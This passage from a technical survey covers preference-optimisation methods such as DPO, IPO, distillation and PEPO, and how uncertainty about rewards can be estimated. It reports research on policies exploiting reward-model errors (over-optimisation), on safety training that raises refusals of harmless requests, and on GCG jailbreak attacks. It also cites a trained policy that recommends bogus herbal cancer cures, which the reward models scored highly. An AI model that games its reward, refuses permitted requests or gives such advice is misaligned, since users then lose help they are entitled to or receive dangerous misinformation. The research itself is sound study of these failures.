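The loss is zero when training has raised the winner's log-odds over the loser by exactly 1 / (2 × beta), and it increases if the policy raises them further. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the winner's target probability is 51% when beta is 10, 62% when beta is 1 and 99% when beta is 0.1.

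In a small test with three responses, *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*, once each. DPO's policy converged on always choosing *a*, whatever the value of beta, while IPO's stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that IPO can also handle preferences that form a cycle, because it does not use the Bradley-Terry model.

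IPO still doesn't account for the amount of evidence. The table shows how often the best-fitting policy picks a over b when beta is 1 and the reference model picks each equally often. For comparison, the policy in the last column uses the most probable reward gap given the labels and a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any labels. The prior here is a bell-shaped distribution of reward gaps with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

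| Labels that favour a | DPO | IPO | Prior on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 62% | 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 62% | 84% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 62% | 99.5% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 55% | 64% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 55% | 70% |

Under IPO, one label moves the policy as far as a thousand unanimous ones, and further than a thousand of which 700 favour the same response. With the prior, the policy moves further as evidence accumulates. The infinite gap therefore results largely from ignoring uncertainty about the reward. IPO keeps the gap finite but still doesn't account for that uncertainty.

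IPO's fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference for the rejected response. If the reference model gives the preferred response 10% and the rejected response 90%, IPO's loss with beta at 1 reaches zero when the preferred response has only 15%. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response whenever the reference model's bias towards it exceeds the target.

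IPO's most important limit is that, like DPO, it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that this does not keep either probability close to its reference value. Most of the probability can still go to responses that nobody compared, as with the three-action robot policy in contrastive preference learning.

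### The 2024 study of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation was already familiar from RLHF, where policies learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it also happens without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the implicit reward gap reaches 1, so it gives the model no incentive to widen the gap further.

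The team trained each combination of model and method with seven values of beta, saving four checkpoints during one pass through the data. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the team used the win rate as the measure of true quality. For all three methods, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

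The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model and were less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest of them showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation. Length also accounted for more of the implicit reward in weaker models, which suggests that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

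The researchers fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had developed for RLHF:

R(d) = d × (A − B × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, A and B are constants, and the win rate takes the place of true reward R. The curve peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1). It returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall, not this particular law.

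Developers could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Infinite gaps cannot be the whole explanation, because IPO and SLiC have finite targets and still over-optimised. A second cause is the freedom the loss leaves for unseen responses. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that chose one of three actions at each step and learned from a single preference. After training with any of the three methods, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probabilities of both recorded sequences fell. This is partly epistemic uncertainty, since nobody has judged the unseen sequences and a cautious method would penalise them for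 that. But the loss also contributes, because moving probability to unseen sequences does not increase it as long as the recorded pair keeps the right ratio.

### Later evidence on over-optimisation

The largest Pythia model in the 2024 study is small by current standards, but researchers later found the same decline in newer models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise the same kind of posts. They compared DPO with their own method, SquaredPO, which raises the effective beta for a response as its probability falls. If a response drops to half its reference probability, its beta doubles. The table shows win rates against the reference model.

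| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline without estimating uncertainty, so the form of the penalty matters. But it barely improved on the reference model. The team used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO.

A theoretical result helps explain why DPO's KL penalty is weak. The same DPO loss follows from both the standard objective, whose penalty covers all possible responses, and another whose penalty covers only the recorded ones. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the recorded responses, the best policy for the second objective cuts every recorded response, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its probability under the reference model.

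In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to answer in a strict format. When trained using DPO with a low beta, it often broke the format. When trained using GRPO, which learns from the model's own new responses, it followed the format 100% of the time, even with no KL penalty. DPO's training pairs don't cover most of the ways an answer can be malformed.

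Like direct methods, training on new responses with an explicit reward model can lead to over-optimisation. In the earlier RLHF run from *Ultra-DPO*, reward and win rate rose together. But when the researchers tested a wider range of KL penalties, policies trained online with an explicit reward model eventually disagreed with held-out human labels more often than they agreed. These errors arise because the reward model gives wrong scores to unfamiliar responses, while those in offline DPO arise because it never scores such responses.

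The *Ultra-DPO* method combines human labels with the policy's own responses, which it scores with the implicit reward. Using only half of the human labels, it beat every other method trained on the full set. When its second KL penalty was close to zero, the policy drifted quickly and its win rate fell.

### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

In the second 2024 experiment, reported in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, without trying to keep them helpful. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it won. Otherwise, a reward model chose the winner.

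| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures come from the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals on more than 70% of prompts, and DPO mostly trained them to prefer one refusal to another.

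Every label that compared a refusal with another kind of response favoured the refusal, but the implicit reward ended up favouring the other responses. If all prompts are treated as a single prompt, the Llama model's share of refusals fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, which corresponds to an implicit reward of −0.80 × beta for refusing. Its share of other responses rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.96 × beta.

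### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement. The gap between the winner and the loser grows, but both become less likely, and other responses gain the lost probability. This can be harmless if those responses mean the same as the winner. In the study of over-optimisation, win rates first rose as the winners' probabilities fell, and declined only later. Developers often train the reference model on the winning responses first, so a policy that moves away from that model will usually make those responses less likely.

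To find out when displacement does harm, Razin and colleagues trained models using one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether they agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
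| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | None notable |

In the last row, the probability shifted to other ways of writing "yes". The shift was damaging when the two answers had similar meanings.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. It represents the prompt as a list of numbers and each word as another list, and a word's score is the inner product of its list and the prompt's. Training on a preference pair moves the prompt's list in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's.

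Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Their shared negative meaning largely cancels out, so the result points towards agreement and ordinariness. The table shows what happens if training moves the prompt's representation by (1, 2) and changes nothing else.

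| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | −5 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Yes | +4 | 5% | 76% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5, which is what the loss rewards, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

The optimiser contributes too. Each training step lowers the score of each word in the rejected response, which raises the score of every alternative to that word in proportion to the alternative's current probability. The most probable alternative therefore gains most. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with a three-class model in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the model to favour one class, then pushed down a second. The third class also lost probability, and only the favoured class gained.

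Their remedy computes each training step at slightly shifted values of the output layer's parameters, which dampens the sharpest changes. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it made the preferred responses more likely and stopped the models' most likely responses from gaining probability. The data and DPO's loss stayed the same, so part of the displacement comes from how training minimises the loss.

### Predicting displacement and filtering the data

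Razin and colleagues developed a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H be the sum of a model's internal representations at every token of a response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H(winner) · H(loser) − H(winner) · H(winner).

A higher score predicts more displacement. If H(winner) is (2, 0), a loser at (0, 2) gives a score of −4, and a more similar loser at (2, 1) gives 0.

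In a test on UltraFeedback, researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The probabilities of the preferred responses fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and a comparison of only their final internal representations, didn't predict the falls.

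For the refusal data, the team adjusted the score for response length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly makes preferred responses more likely also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. DPO also worked on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models.

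The lack of an uncertainty estimate explains only a small part of this failure. The labels never conflicted over whether to refuse, and adding more pairs of the same kind made the result worse. Comparing two refusals gives no information about complying, which left some epistemic uncertainty, so a pessimistic method could have penalised compliance. But the reference model already refused most of these requests, so a penalty that actually kept the policy close to it would have limited the damage without any uncertainty estimate. Comparing several trained policies might not have exposed the problem either, since policies that start from the same model and learn from the same pairs could all shift in the same direction.

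The data were the most direct cause, because changing them alone reversed the result. The loss made the failure possible by rewarding only the difference between two responses. IPO has the same weakness, and Razin and colleagues also found displacement with it.

### Safety training with DPO in 2026

More recent safety training usually compares safe responses with unsafe ones, which avoids the worst of this problem but can still lead to overfitting. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about each response. This measure, called mutual information, describes the model's predictions and does not estimate uncertainty in the reward. They split a safety dataset into pairs whose two responses had similar values and pairs whose values were very different.

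DPO produced larger reward gaps on the unbalanced pairs but safer models on the balanced ones. For Mistral-7B, the model trained on balanced pairs scored 1.3 percentage points higher on StrongReject, a test with harmful requests, and 4 points higher on XSTest, another safety test. These differences are modest, but developers who chose the dataset with the larger reward gap would have ended up with the less safe model.

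The B-DPO method gives less weight to whichever response has the higher mutual information. If the preferred response's value is twice the rejected one's, the preferred response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. The table shows how often models responded safely to StrongReject's requests and to GCG attacks, which add an automatically generated string to a harmful request.

| Model | StrongReject: before | DPO | B-DPO | GCG: before | DPO | B-DPO |
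|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

DPO made all three models safer against plain harmful requests but made two of them more vulnerable to GCG attacks. B-DPO improved both results for every model by reweighting the same data, which suggests that much of the overfitting came from how the loss used each preference pair.

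Safety training can also make models refuse too often. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on a dataset of responses labelled for safety. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, greatly reduced harmful answers. But the models also refused more harmless requests, wrote worse answers and became less likely to produce the preferred responses. IPO avoided most of the excess refusals but made the models only slightly safer.

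In the 2024 experiment, DPO had reduced refusals. The data may explain the contrast, since most pairs in that experiment compared two refusals. In either case, the comparisons don't specify how far a preference should extend to other requests. Uncertainty estimates might help by marking harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and that no rater has judged.

Cherednichenko and Klypa instead changed the loss. Their method, also called Suan, rewards the policy for ranking responses in the right order and penalises it separately for each recorded response whose probability moves away from its reference value. In their tests on Llama 3.1, a larger beta reliably kept Suan's policy closer to the reference model. With DPO and SafeDPO, changing beta had no predictable effect on drift, and at beta = 0.01 the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, which made its safety score meaningless.

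## Uncertainty borrowed from explicit reward models

Changes to DPO's loss or data can limit over-optimisation, but the policy still learns as if every reward estimate were equally reliable. Developers can gauge that reliability by training several explicit reward models and seeing where their scores differ. Two methods from 2024 use such models while keeping DPO's simple supervised training.

### Reward model distillation

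Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train an explicit reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy so that its implicit reward agrees with that model. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

(explicit reward gap − implicit reward gap)².

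The implicit reward gap is the same quantity as in DPO. Using gaps instead of single scores again removes Z(x), the sum over all possible responses.

Suppose the explicit model scores one response 2 points above another. The loss is 4 at the start of training, when the implicit gap is zero, falls to zero when the gap reaches 2, and rises to 1 if the gap grows to 3. With a single label for the pair, DPO would keep widening the gap without limit, whereas any reward model that outputs finite scores sets a finite target.

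The loss doesn't use preference labels, so developers can train on as many unlabelled pairs as the reward model can score. The reward model also doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model or be the same size as the policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as RLHF if the pairs cover every possible response and the policy can represent any distribution. However, real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

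Other researchers developed similar losses at about the same time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists several, including REBEL, which applies the squared loss to new responses during training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes NVIDIA's 2024 version, which allows other measures of the distance between the two gaps.

Distillation from one reward model doesn't account for uncertainty, because the policy copies that model's best guess however little data supports it.

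### Optimising against a family of reward models

The cautious version uses a family of plausible reward models, which should include at least one good approximation of the true reward. The policy maximises

the smallest value, over all reward models r in the family, of (average r under the policy − average r under the reference model) − beta × KL(policy, reference model).

Subtracting the reference model's average score removes any constant by which one reward model scores everything higher than another. The policy then has to improve on the reference model even under the reward model that scores its changes lowest.

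This form of caution can vary with the amount of evidence. Suppose the family contains every reward gap in the 95% interval from the seven-in-ten example, beta is 1, and the reference policy gives a and b equal probability. After ten comparisons, some of these gaps favour a and others favour b, so any change looks harmful under at least one of them and the policy keeps picking a 50% of the time. After a thousand comparisons, every gap favours a, and the policy picks a 67% of the time.

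The choice of reward model family matters for the same reason. A small family may not contain a good one, and a very broad family keeps the policy from moving away from the reference model.

To turn the objective into a loss, Fisch and colleagues consider the policies that are each optimal for one reward model in the family. They state that the solution is the one closest to the reference model. Their proof exchanges the order of a maximum and a minimum, which generally requires the family to include every weighted average of its members. The result can fail for a short list of models. Suppose the reference model picks a and b equally often, one reward model scores a above b by 2, and another scores b above a by 1. The optimal policy closest to the reference model picks b 73% of the time, and the first reward model scores this policy below the reference model. The objective is highest if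 the policy stays at 50%. The result becomes correct if the family also includes the weighted averages of the two reward models, because one of these scores a and b equally.

In practice, the researchers minimise

the smallest distillation loss over the family + gamma × KL(reference model, policy),

where gamma sets the strength of caution. They choose the reward model with the smallest loss separately for each batch of data, so the policy follows whichever model it already matches best. The caution comes from the KL term, whose arguments are in the opposite order from RLHF's penalty. If the reference model picks each of two responses half the time, RLHF's penalty never exceeds 0.69, even for a policy that drops one of them entirely. The reversed penalty grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero.

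Adding the reversed penalty to the ordinary DPO loss gives pessimistic DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Like IPO, it has a finite optimal reward gap for a single pair, but it handles related comparisons better. Suppose c beats b and b beats a, and IPO's target for each gap is 1. IPO then puts c ahead of a by 2. Another label ranking c above a should strengthen that conclusion, but it reduces the lead to 1.33 because IPO also pushes this gap toward 1. In simulations, the extra label had almost no effect on pessimistic DPO.

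### Results on biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on Reddit summaries whose labels had a length bias. They relabelled every pair using a reward model trained on human preferences, which served as the true reward and scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The sets in which the shorter summary usually won were the hardest, because the true reward tended to favour longer ones.

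For the cautious version, the team trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the training data favoured short summaries or neither length, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When at least 70% of labels favoured long summaries, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO did not improve on the distillation methods, which suggests that the explicit reward model mattered more than the additional KL penalty.

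The five models helped because some did not share the bias of the full training set. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy's implicit reward often best matched a reward model trained on a subset that favoured long ones. But the team had created that variety deliberately, knowing which feature was misleading. When they instead used checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, they found no improvement. A hospital that doesn't know which biases its labels contain could not design its reward models this way.

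On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the team introduced no bias, the gains were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the five-model version beat the reference model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single model won and lost equally often.

### Uncertainty-penalised DPO

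DPO's updates are largest where a label disagrees with the implicit reward, so a wrong label can have an especially strong effect. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertainty estimates from reward models to weaken such updates.

They replace the reward r in RLHF's objective with r − u, where u is the uncertainty of a response's reward, such as the standard deviation of several models' scores. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

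reference probability × exp((r − u) / beta).

Rearranging as in DPO gives

r = implicit reward + u + beta × log Z(x).

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the last term and leaves the loss

−log σ(implicit reward gap + u(winner) − u(loser)).

In the seven-in-ten example, suppose a's uncertainty is 0.5 higher than b's. The best implicit gap falls from 0.85 to 0.35, and the policy picks a 59% of the time instead of 70%. But with only one label, the loss still falls as the gap grows, so the penalty only slows the gap's growth towards infinity.

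Another weakness is that equal uncertainties cancel, so if the reward models disagree strongly about both responses, the update is as large as if they agreed perfectly. Houliston and colleagues therefore tried adding the two uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other. Their main method multiplies the reward by exp(−u/τ), where u is the uncertainty and the developer chooses τ. In the loss, this multiplies each implicit reward by exp(u/τ).

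The table shows how these changes affect the size of an update, relative to beta. Both responses have an uncertainty of 0.69 and τ is 1, so the multiplier is 2.

| Implicit reward gap so far | DPO | Difference of uncertainties | Sum of uncertainties | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The sum shrinks updates on ambiguous pairs from the start. Multiplication doubles the first update and shrinks only the later ones, because the policy reaches the same fit at half the reward gap. Multiplication also isn't always cautious, since shrinking a reward of −2 to −1 makes an uncertain bad response look better. Its effect depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which comparisons cannot determine. Z(x) also no longer cancels when the two responses have different multipliers, so the researchers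 assume it is close to 1 and leave it out.

### Results from the penalised versions

The experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, with about 161,000 training pairs. Houliston and colleagues trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a random 90% of the pairs. On average these models ranked 67% of new pairs correctly. The policy was GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). The team tried average penalties of about 10%, 30% and 50% of the average implicit reward, and 30% generally worked best.

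The table shows the five models' average scores for new responses to 500 test prompts and to the 50 prompts whose recorded responses had the most uncertain rewards. All the penalised versions use the 30% setting.

| | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Difference of uncertainties | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.04 | −0.35 |
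| Multiplication | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 0.31 | −0.35 |

Multiplication scored highest of the trained policies in both columns. The sum of uncertainties, which most directly weakens updates on ambiguous pairs, scored lowest on uncertain prompts. Multiplication may therefore have succeeded for a reason other than weakening those updates, such as its larger early updates. DPO was a weak baseline because it barely improved on the reference model and needed extensive tuning.

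A more serious problem is that the same five reward models supplied the uncertainties and scored the results. One test prompt asked which herbs could cure cancer. The dataset's preferred answer warned against using herbs and scored 0.65, with an uncertainty of 0.25. A policy trained with the difference penalty listed supposed remedies, including "Lampshade". That answer scored 3.13, with an uncertainty of only 0.27. All five models overrated it, and their agreement made the score look reliable. Showing that the penalty improved answers would require an independent judge, human or automated.

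### Uncertainty without a separate reward model

In an appendix, Houliston and colleagues propose using the uncertainty of the implicit reward instead, which would remove the need for a separate model. They suggest measuring predictive entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses, or training the policy with Bayesian methods, but they tested neither. Entropy would be an imperfect substitute, because it can be high even when people's preferences are well known, as when a request for a short poem has many good answers.

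Researchers have since put other measures of uncertainty into the DPO loss. *TUR-DPO* (2026) scores each response's content and structure, subtracts an uncertainty penalty and uses the result to adjust the reward gap. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) learn a noise level for each prompt together with the policy. A large reward gap with noisy labels looks the same as a small gap with clean ones if the data contain only ordinary choices, so they also use ratings of preference strength and prove when these are enough to identify the noise level. This noise corresponds more closely to rater disagreement than to epistemic uncertainty.

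### How much identical reward models disagree

The usefulness of a borrowed uncertainty estimate depends on what the differences between reward models represent. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, and used them to score responses to four groups of test prompts on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the median variance across the models for the preferred response's score and for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores.

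| Test prompts | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. But much of the variation comes from some models scoring both responses higher than others do, which doesn't affect preferences. On reasoning prompts, the models gave very different scores but almost identical gaps between the two responses' scores.

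Measuring uncertainty one response at a time would therefore overstate it. Houliston and colleagues' sum of uncertainties does this because it treats the two responses' errors as if they always added up. Centring each model's scores for a pair around zero reduces the problem, and *RewardUQ* includes a term for this in its ensemble training.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared ways of using the variance in reinforcement learning. The most familiar way is to subtract it from the reward. Their own method measures each reward relative to an average for the prompt, then divides the result by the reward's variance. Suppose one response scores 2 points above average with a variance of 4, and another scores 1 point above average with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of the variance gives 1.6 and 0.95, which still favors the first response. Dividing by the variance gives 0.5 and 2, which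 favors the second response, whose reward is less uncertain.

The table shows how often policies based on Qwen2.5-7B scored worse than the reference model on a separate reward model, which was treated as the ground truth. Each column gives a different limit on how far the policy could move. The variances came from twenty reward models.

| Method | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
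| Ordinary PPO | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Variance subtracted | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

The last two methods used the same kind of uncertainty estimate, so how a method applies it can matter a lot. With the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the three methods performed similarly under tight limits, and division reduced the risk from 38% to 25% under the loosest limit. These experiments used PPO, so they don't show whether division would help in a DPO-style loss.

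*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) demonstrates the danger of noisy reward estimates with a simulation in which a policy chose among three options, the worst of which had the noisiest estimate. Trusting the estimates left the policy worse than random choice in 39% of trials, while accounting for their variance reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation used the exact variances, which developers of real systems don't have.

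### Comparing the estimators

*RewardUQ* compares four common ways to obtain these estimates:

- An ensemble of small networks scores responses using the internal representations of one fixed language model.
- A LoRA ensemble trains several sets of small adjustments to the language model's layers.
- A Bayesian linear head has a probability distribution over the weights of a single scoring layer.
- Dropout on a DPO policy randomly switches off parts of its final representation and measures how much the implicit reward changes.

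The researchers trained the estimators on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Each estimator gives an interval for every reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, if the intervals are 1 ± 0.4 and 0 ± 0.4, the reward gap could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8, so the chance that people prefer the first response is between 55% and 86%. The main score goes up for confident predictions that are right and down for confident ones that are wrong.

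The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that use fixed representations did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model, whereas the LoRA ensemble and dropout on the DPO policy did better when they started from a general language model. Houliston and colleagues' idea of using the implicit reward's own uncertainty is therefore worth testing, although the comparison covered only policies with up to 4 billion parameters.

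In *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues provide some evidence that a Bayesian estimate of reward can improve the responses people receive. They used it to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and this reduced over-optimisation. The reward model can score new responses in this procedure, whereas offline DPO only uses rewards for recorded ones.

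### Why calibration matters

A calibrated model's predicted probabilities match observed rates. If it gives 1,000 responses a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer about 700 of them. In *RewardUQ*'s closer look at two model sizes, predicted probabilities differed from observed ones by less than 10 percentage points on average. The intervals rarely missed the observed rate, with an average error below 1 point. But an interval from 0% to 100% never misses, so the number of confident predictions matters too. Larger models gained less than expected for their size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

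The size of an uncertainty estimate matters, as well as how it ranks responses. Hahami and colleagues derive a default penalty equal to the variance divided by twice beta, so an ensemble whose standard deviation is half the true value produces a quarter of the right penalty. Developers can compensate by tuning the penalty's strength if the error is the same everywhere, but not if the ensemble is overconfident only on unusual requests, where caution is most useful.

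Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. For K models with normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimate has a typical relative error of √(2 / (K − 1)). This is 71% for the five models Houliston and colleagues used, and 32% for twenty. These figures cover only chance variation between models, not mistakes they all share.

The default penalty can also be too severe. It is exact for bell-shaped distributions, and for others it approximates the cautious reward

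−beta × log(average of exp(−r / beta)).

This formula gives the average score when beta is very large and the lowest score when beta is very small. Suppose four reward models score a response at 1 and a fifth scores it at −1. If beta is 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the default penalty gives 0.20. If beta is 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84 and the default penalty gives −3.40. Because −3.40 is far below any of the five scores, a developer who uses the default penalty with a small beta and a few models that disagree could reject a good response for no valid reason.

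### The cost of bringing reward models back

Both repairs avoid reinforcement learning, but they still require reward models. Developers can use these to score the whole dataset once, in parallel, before training the policy. Fisch and colleagues trained each reward model on 3,000 batches of 64 pairs and the policy on 10,000 batches of 16, so training five reward models processed six times as many pairs as training the policy. Several small scoring heads on one language model would need much less compute, though their errors may be more alike than those of separate models.

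In return, developers can test the reward for length bias, then correct the reward or remove a faulty model from the family before the policy learns from it. But they also take on the faults of explicit reward models, including confident errors like the high score for the herbal remedies.

The borrowed uncertainty also covers only the responses that the reward models score. In both sets of experiments, these were the recorded pairs, so the estimates didn't directly measure uncertainty about unfamiliar responses that might gain probability during training. Distillation could include such responses because it doesn't need labels, but developers would have to generate the responses first.

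After training, the policy's implicit reward is again a single number for each response. A developer who keeps the reward models can run them on new responses and send those whose scores differ widely to a person. Someone who receives only the policy and its reference model can recover the implicit reward but not the uncertainty that helped shape it.

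## Uncertainty from an ensemble of directly trained policies

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without a reward model by training several policies directly on comparisons and seeing where they differ. Barla and colleagues at EPFL do this with pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO). PEPO is the strongest counterexample to the claim that direct methods cannot represent uncertainty, although it makes a policy more cautious without giving users a measure of confidence.

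### How PEPO trains and combines policies

PEPO splits the comparisons into L parts of equal size and trains one policy on each, so a chance error in one part's labels affects only one policy. The policies share a single language model and differ only in their LoRA adapters, each roughly 1% of the model's size. The loss for a pair is DPO's with a shift λ inside the logistic function:

−log σ(implicit reward gap + λ).

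With a positive shift, a smaller gap explains the same preferences. In the theory, λ depends on the evidence. If a beats b w times in n comparisons, the shift makes the fitted gap what it would be for w wins in n + 2 comparisons. Seven wins in ten then give a gap of log(7/5) = 0.34 instead of 0.85, while 700 wins in 1,000 give 0.84. In their experiments, however, Barla and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every pair. That lowers the gap from 0.85 to about 0.81 whether there are ten comparisons or a thousand, so nearly all of the caution must come from how PEPO combines the policies.

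For each response, PEPO takes the lowest value that any policy gives it and rescales the results to add up to 1:

PEPO's probability of y is proportional to the minimum over policies ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) × exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

The correction ζ_ℓ(x) is the average of log(π_ℓ / π_ref) over the responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. It gives the policies' implicit rewards a common zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. The combined policy is the one RLHF would produce if it rewarded each response with the lowest of the L implicit rewards.

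Suppose two policies share a reference model that gives responses a, b and c equal probability, and each response appears equally often in both parts of the data. The two corrections are then equal, so they cancel.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Average | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 67% |
| b | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 17% |
| c | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 17% |

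Neither policy gives *a* its highest probability, but PEPO usually picks *a* because both give it a fairly high one. Averaging the policies would produce *b* or *c* 60% of the time.

All the policies start from the same reference model, so they may agree about a response that no rater has judged. Their agreement therefore doesn't always reflect evidence from the preference data.

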